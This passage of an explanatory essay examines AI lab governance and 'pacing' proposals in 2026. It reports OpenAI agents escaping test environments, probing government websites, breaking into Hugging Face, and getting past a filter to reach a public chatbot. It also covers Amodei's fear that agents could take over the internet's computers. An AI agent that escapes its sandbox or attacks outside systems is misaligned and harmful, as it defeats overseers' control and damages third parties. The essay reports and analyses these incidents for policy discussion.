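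Meanwhile OpenAI was testing Astra, a new model that had played no part in the break-in. On the night of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

By 1 September it had confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra safe enough to release with new safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, did so in 56% of trials. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

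None of OpenAI's three accounts mentions its board or the safety committee. The committee may well have taken part, since its job is to oversee development. But an embarrassing accident had just given managers enough reason to pause on their own.

OpenAI's written framework also required it to slow Astra down until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at the Critical threshold. A published rule can restrain managers even if no director enforces it, because breaking it would be embarrassing. But the framework cannot fully explain the first pause, which Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates to July, before the Astra finding.

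The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The public learned of the wider pause hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites that summer. The pause ended on 1 October.

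Paul Christiano had joined the Foundation's board and safety committee on 9 September, eleven days before the incident, and may have pressed for the wider pause. But a second escape within months would have alarmed managers even without him, and the company had assumed in its safety argument that the model could not reach the internet.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out permanent changes. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Frontier training runs offline, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) also reports. Under rules from August, the teams on call are expected to pause an activity if monitors flag a likely breach and the teams cannot rule it out within 30 minutes.

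Part-time directors could never react that fast, but they can set the rules, check that staff follow them and take part in the slower reviews. The review before staff use would be especially valuable to the safety committee, because the published description of its powers mentions only releases.

### Has the safety committee stopped a release?

OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the committee blocked any release. Kolter's testimony about requested delays is the closest thing to a record of the committee using its power. Requests may be enough if managers know the committee could insist on a delay.

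In an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2025) published, Kolter said the four-person committee's concerns went well beyond existential risks, to "the entire swath of safety and security issues". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. The requests he later testified to are evidence that the committee does something, but not that it changed a decision against managers' wishes, because managers might have agreed with every request or asked for more time themselves.

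### What staff can do

Employees reversed the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and no outside director has achieved as much since. Employees can also push a company towards caution. In September 2026 Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down together with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that this followed resignations, viral warnings from former researchers, and disclosures that agents had escaped their test environments. Nobody can separate the effect of the resignations from that of the escapes.

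Employees can resign without legal protection, but doing so removes a worried person from the company. Speaking out used to be riskier because, until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after press reports.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The act doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper instead. General whistleblower laws cover other employees, but mostly when they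 report a breach of the law, and much risky AI development is legal.

Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible violations of its safety policy. Such channels help directors only if the reports reach them.

### What governments and courts can do

The clearest case of outsiders overruling a lab came from the US government. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic publicly disputed the grounds for the order but disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it could not reliably check nationalities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Mythos 5 returned only for some American organisations. AllMind puts the outage at 18 days.

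Anthropic's managers would not have done this on their own. No board or trust at a leading lab is known to have withdrawn a model already on sale.

But a government has its own aims. Within four months, one department punished Anthropic for limiting what its model could do, and another made it withdraw models that the company considered safe to sell. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Some lawmakers want stronger powers to stop dangerous systems, and in August they were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

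Courts act only when someone with the right to sue does so. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that they rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. Only substantial shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation over its mission, and the California law offers a way around that limit.

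The nonprofits still have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to a company's conduct, which should help. Persuading a judge to halt an entire line of research will be much harder, since most of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened. Judge Lin made a more ordinary use of a court's power when she stopped the government from punishing a company for past speech.

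### Do companies with a mission behave differently?

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain "amoral drift", in which a company can lose its scruples even when most of its shareholders have some.

Suppose a company has a million shares, each worth $100 if the company behaves well and $110 if it pollutes, and the pollution would do $30 million of damage to others. A shareholder with one share values a dollar of harm to strangers at a tenth of a cent. Their vote matters only if it is decisive, in which case voting for pollution would gain them $10 and cause harm that they value at $30,000, so they vote against it.

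Now suppose a bidder who plans to pollute offers $105 a share. The same shareholder gains a guaranteed $5 by selling, and a single share will almost never decide whether the bid succeeds. Nearly all the shareholders therefore sell, and the company pollutes.

Anthropic's founders and trust, and OpenAI's Foundation, can block a takeover of this kind. They are less able to stop gradual change that comes through employees, because each engineer who moves to a faster lab for better pay changes very little alone.

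Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that even inventive structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive, and warned that independent directors do not automatically look after society. He, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel had tested a similar concern in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), a study of more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms under state laws that let directors consider workers, suppliers and communities. The directors won gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but very rarely negotiated protection for anyone else.

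That is fairly strong evidence that allowing directors to consider the public changes little by itself. But these were ordinary companies about to be sold, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors must consider the public and may have taken the job for that reason.

Evidence on public benefit corporations themselves is weaker. Haskell Murray found in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he examined had complied with their state's requirement to report publicly on their mission. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon counted nearly 300 public benefit corporations that had raised about $2.5 billion of venture capital, much of it from conventional investors, so the form evidently does not deter them. Neither result shows whether such companies cause less harm, and a fair comparison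 is difficult because founders who choose the form probably cared more about the public to begin with.

In Denmark, which has a longer record of mission-bound control, foundations own several of the largest companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that such companies replace managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than others. A similar owner may help an AI lab to be patient, but may also be slower to dismiss its chief executive.

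Some mission guardians have defied a company's owners. The law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter found only three for-profit businesses whose guardians could override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts a dispute at Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 the ice-cream maker's independent board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the following months, though other troubles at the company probably contributed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent.

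OpenAI's directors also had their most dramatic decision, the firing of Sam Altman, reversed. Fried thinks the attempt to remove him left the company less safe, because Altman kept his job while the directors and researchers most worried about safety left. He expects guardians whom investors can remove, like Anthropic's trustees, to push for what they want without going too far. Evidence from only three companies is closer to anecdote than to a statistical finding, but it suggests that guardians may do better by influencing managers quietly than by confronting them.

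### Why influence is hard to see

Outsiders can find little evidence of a safety committee's influence when managers change their plans to avoid a veto. Suppose two labs each consider 20 releases. At the first, managers want to rush five but delay them because they expect the committee to object. At the second, managers choose the same five delays on their own, and the committee would have approved anything. At both labs, outsiders see 15 prompt releases, five delays and no vetoes.

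Counting vetoes would not solve this. A committee that blocks five releases may simply be facing more reckless managers than one that never has to block any. Useful disclosure would have to cover what managers wanted before the directors became involved:

- the managers' written recommendation, dated before the committee saw it, and the final decision
- each delay, test or safeguard that the committee requested, and whether managers accepted it
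- votes and dissenting opinions
- the contracts that define the committee's or trust's powers.

The companies could publish most of this a year late, without technical details, and give away few secrets. They have little legal reason to publish it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because so little has to be public. According to loops, Anthropic's trust doesn't have to make any public filings about the agreement that governs it.

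Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish the report annually. The trustees could use the commentary to list the decisions they advised on and what managers did with the advice. OpenAI's Foundation could do the same in its reports, and California's attorney general could ask about such cases at the regular meetings OpenAI has agreed to hold.

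Managers could make even a good record misleading by first proposing something reckless and then letting the committee improve it. An outside reviewer who interviewed staff and read the earlier drafts would have a reasonable chance of noticing this. METR has already done similar work inside Anthropic on the speed of the company's research, so reviewing how directors affected a few past releases seems feasible.

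## Can rival labs agree to slow down?

The leaders of several frontier labs said in 2026 that the industry should slow down, but the labs have not agreed to do so. So far, each has restrained only itself, for a period it chose. An agreement would need a limit that rivals can measure and check, and a way around American competition law, which generally forbids competitors from jointly holding back their products.

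### From pausing to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading labs did. Amodei now argues that a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

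Later that year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme that depends on test results instead of a fixed date:

1. Labs test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A lab whose model fails pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other labs learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
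5. The labs resume once they meet certain safety thresholds.

Labs could slow down voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract to do so, or hire one auditor to test all their models. A government could also require a slowdown by law. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea promising but warned that an agreement between labs might break competition law.

The third step makes the scheme more than a company's own safety framework, but the labs still have nothing like that step. When OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, no arrangement obliged its rivals to pause too.

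### A year of proposals

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reported that AI was already speeding up the company's development work. Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI if necessary, Scientific American reports. Anthropic said the leading labs would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told the magazine he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

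Anthropic's loose model for an agreement was the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range nuclear missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty worked for many years, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. An AI training run is harder to inspect than a missile because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers.

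In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other labs signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The signatories could pressure their employers but could not commit them to anything.

On 12 September Amodei published his own essay on pacing. He worried that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

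Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported the idea (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

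Over the following weeks, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards and explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. On 30 November, both companies published more detailed ideas.

Altman and Greg Brockman set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The second is that labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

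Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since principles can be stated before a specific limit is set, but the current principles contain no limit that a lab could break.

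| Date (2026) | Who | Request to governments or the industry | Commitment or action of its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | Anthropic | A global way to slow or pause, with proof | No pause of its own |
| July | Lab employees | A slower pace | None possible |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Outside evaluators in every lab, common limits on speed, talks with China | Outside evaluators |
| 12 September | OpenAI | Support for pacing | Outside evaluators |
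| 30 November | Anthropic | A federal law with five parts | A 14-day wait, a delayed training run, a pause in new releases |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Shared limits and proof of safeguards | No specific limit |

OpenAI has done more than the last row suggests. It had already paused its most capable models in September, after one of them reached the internet. That pause was a response to an incident, whereas Anthropic says that no incident or credible concern about one prompted its training delay.

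### The November plan

Amodei wants Congress to pass a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would start by requiring them to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Most current safety rules focus on release, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before their release.

Government agencies, or organisations they license, would then test and audit the models. The government could block a commercial release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a clearly defined administrative process to avoid secret or arbitrary decisions. He has a practical reason to care about the procedure, because the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June on grounds that the company disputed.

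Each company would also have to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who would check that its precautions were adequate and worked as described. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

The plan's newest part is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models, and a qualified agency could extend this period substantially. The waiting period is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement without any human involvement or understanding.

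Suppose a lab's newest model can build a better one in ten days, and each model is needed to build the next. Without a wait, the lab could produce 36 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would cut that to about five, and a 90-day wait to fewer than four. If each model took a year to build, a 60-day wait would add only a sixth to the time. The rule therefore slows development most when development is fastest, which is the situation that worries Amodei.

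In practice, older models would keep helping during the wait, so progress would slow less than this. Labs might also argue that a new model was not "significantly" more capable, or make many small improvements that each fell below the threshold.

Amodei is open to two ways of pacing AI development, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A government could limit the computing power that labs use for AI research, or it could block models above a certain capability until their safeguards improve. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards a lab for making its models safer.

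Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers a limit on computing power. He works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and thinks regulators cannot yet assess a model's risks without making contested judgements. A computing limit would be much easier to enforce, but it would restrict careful and careless labs equally.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

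Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. Its next model was due to start pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, in November. Anthropic has delayed this by at least six weeks, to January. It wants to use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial." He wrote that the gap between the leading American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead and roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months.

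These fractions assume that starting six weeks late means finishing six weeks late, which may not be true, because Anthropic's engineers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. In Lifland's model, the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. A chart that Anthropic published on 4 December gives this suspicion some support. It includes an unreleased model from November with a much better pretraining score than its predecessors, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The company therefore had a strong new model to work on during the delay, which made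 the delay less of a sacrifice but does not show that it was fake.

Anthropic has also adopted its own waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities, although it can still use it for safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The period he wants Congress to impose is four to six times as long.

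Lifland nevertheless thinks the shorter wait matters more than the training delay, if a lab keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. He estimates the shorter wait would postpone AI that can do all AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and he generously assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

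Moving staff may turn out to be the biggest sacrifice. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Some are among its most senior capability researchers. Unlike a delay, these moves both slow capability work and increase safety work, for as long as the staff stay in their new jobs.

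### What would the labs measure?

Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, "The problem with getting pacing done is that no one knows what that means." Reece points out that Amodei's essay is mostly about how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's is about how far ahead of people it gets. A limit on either requires a measure of capability that rival labs accept.

OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, with lower scores being better. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or fragment that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

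On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores and suggested common limits based partly on them. A lab would promise not to cross the next limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

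A limit on loss would not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could stop just short of the limit in pretraining and then make its model much better at hacking or AI research without changing its loss. Losses are also comparable only if the labs test their models on the same text, since some text is easier to predict.

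Other measures have problems too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Computing power is easier to measure, but a limit based on it could miss some of the best models. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, according to a 机器之心 report on a post by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish.

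The most practical answer is to use several measures and let any one of them trigger a review. Pachocki's proposal already allows measures other than loss. The exchange of scores is encouraging in itself, because labs rarely share this kind of data and Anthropic replied within two weeks.

### Who would check?

Each lab would want proof that the others were keeping to the limit. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic, so a competitor would find it a less convincing judge than METR.

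Employee-like access should make it hard to hide a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks. The waiting period is harder to check because research on how to monitor a model can also reveal how to make it more capable. An evaluator would have to judge whether each project counted as safety work.

Commercial secrets are another difficulty. After Anthropic's redactions, METR could publish its main conclusions about the company's research but not most of the key evidence. A pacing agreement could work similarly, with evaluators telling rivals only whether a lab had complied. Rivals would have to trust that judgement without seeing the evidence, so it would help if the same evaluators worked in every lab and a government licensed them.

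### Would an agreement be legal?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone who wins damages under American competition law can receive three times their loss. An agreement among labs to delay products would be an obvious target for a lawsuit.

Safety is a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. This is very close to the argument that AI labs are in a race to the bottom. The Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not replace that decision with their own.

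Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". A law that imposed the limits would solve most of the legal problem, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Competitors are generally allowed to lobby together for such a law. Without one, each lab could adopt a limit independently, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. This is legally much safer than an agreement, provided the labs have no private understanding, but a lab could drop its limit whenever it liked.

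The president could also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participating companies a defence against competition claims. This would be quicker than a new law, but it needs a president who wants the labs to slow down.

### Rivals who stay out

Musk, Altman and Hassabis supported pacing AI development in September, but none of their companies has announced a waiting period like Anthropic's. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, a day before Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement. In the worked example of a race between two labs, the risk barely fell when only one of them was careful.

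A federal law would cover every American company near the frontier, including those that never supported one. Until one passes, Amodei relies on setting an example. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This might spread an inexpensive precaution, but it is less likely to persuade a competitor to give up months of sales.

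American law cannot make Chinese labs slow down. Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough for American labs to be careful, and he wants stronger export controls to protect that lead. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help build trust but does not limit either country's AI progress.

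Lifland estimates that the full waiting period would cause a delay of two to five months, which fits within a lead of six to twelve months. Chinese labs might also slow down, to the extent that they learn by copying American models. But the capability lag is shorter than six months by some measures, and the United States can't use the same months of its lead for a second delay.

Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem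 is. If it is as hard as Lifland thinks, a domestic law will not provide nearly enough time.

### Washington and the states

Washington dismissed the September plan as a hoax, according to Parekh, and President Trump has said the country will not be putting on brakes. But the administration does not oppose every part of the plan, and it seems more open to inspection than to delay. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

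Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh notes, and their leader in the House of Representatives has promised to make AI regulation a priority. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. The labs might have to wait for a new president before any law forces them to slow down.

Lotz (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that states have led AI regulation so far. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors and how involved those assessors were with each new frontier model, but it does not itself require developers to hire one. The state cannot use the act to block a training run. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eleven minutes in the second quarter of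 2026.

A compulsory audit can also be weaker than it sounds. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit of the tools for bias. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers had a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applied to their tools, so a missing audit did not prove a violation. An AI law that let labs decide which models were "significantly" more capable would have the same weakness.

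Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to demand more in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the new rules.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

The companies asking for these rules are already ahead. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. An established lab can easily afford audits and evaluators, while a newcomer with a promising model might not be able to. A capability limit could also stop a rival from overtaking the leaders with a much more capable model, and controls on exports to China would hold back some of their cheapest competitors.

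Amodei's main reply is that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would not have to follow it. The law could even help followers catch up. Suppose a rival is three months behind and the law makes the leader advance at half speed. If the law does not yet cover the rival, the rival will catch up in six months.

The proposal to keep full liability also counts against the charge, because companies that write self-serving rules usually want protection from lawsuits in return. And the rules would have imposed large costs on Anthropic itself, whose business plan depends on using AI to automate AI research.

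These replies are fairly convincing about the waiting period but less so about the capability limits. A rival that reaches the limit has to stop there alongside the leaders, who already have the customers. A government could reduce the leaders' advantage by paying for the evaluations and by letting labs of any size go ahead if they have better safeguards. It should also keep the labs from choosing the evaluators or writing the tests. Some of the critics have their own interests too, including Huang, whose company sells chips to most of the labs that would slow down.

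### Going first

Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators even if other labs didn't, but that any real slowdown had to cover the whole industry. A month later, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for other labs.

The two positions are compatible if the delay is short. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not stop alone while competitors passed it. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains the reasoning with rough numbers. If things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic rushes and gets to powerful AI first, and 60% of the time when another lab gets there first, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

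Stopping is a better bet if it might persuade other labs to slow down. Suppose a coordinated slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%. Stopping alone would then be worthwhile if it had more than a two-thirds chance of bringing the others along. If the other labs are nearly as careful as Anthropic, so that the chance of a good outcome if they carry on without it is 75% rather than 60%, the threshold falls to one-third. The case for continuing therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's belief that it is much safer than its rivals, and any competitor finds it easy to believe that about itself.

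A six-week delay avoids most of this bet, though Anthropic's lead was so narrow that the company could lose first place in that time. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. Investors may have approved of the caution or concluded that it would cost the company very little.
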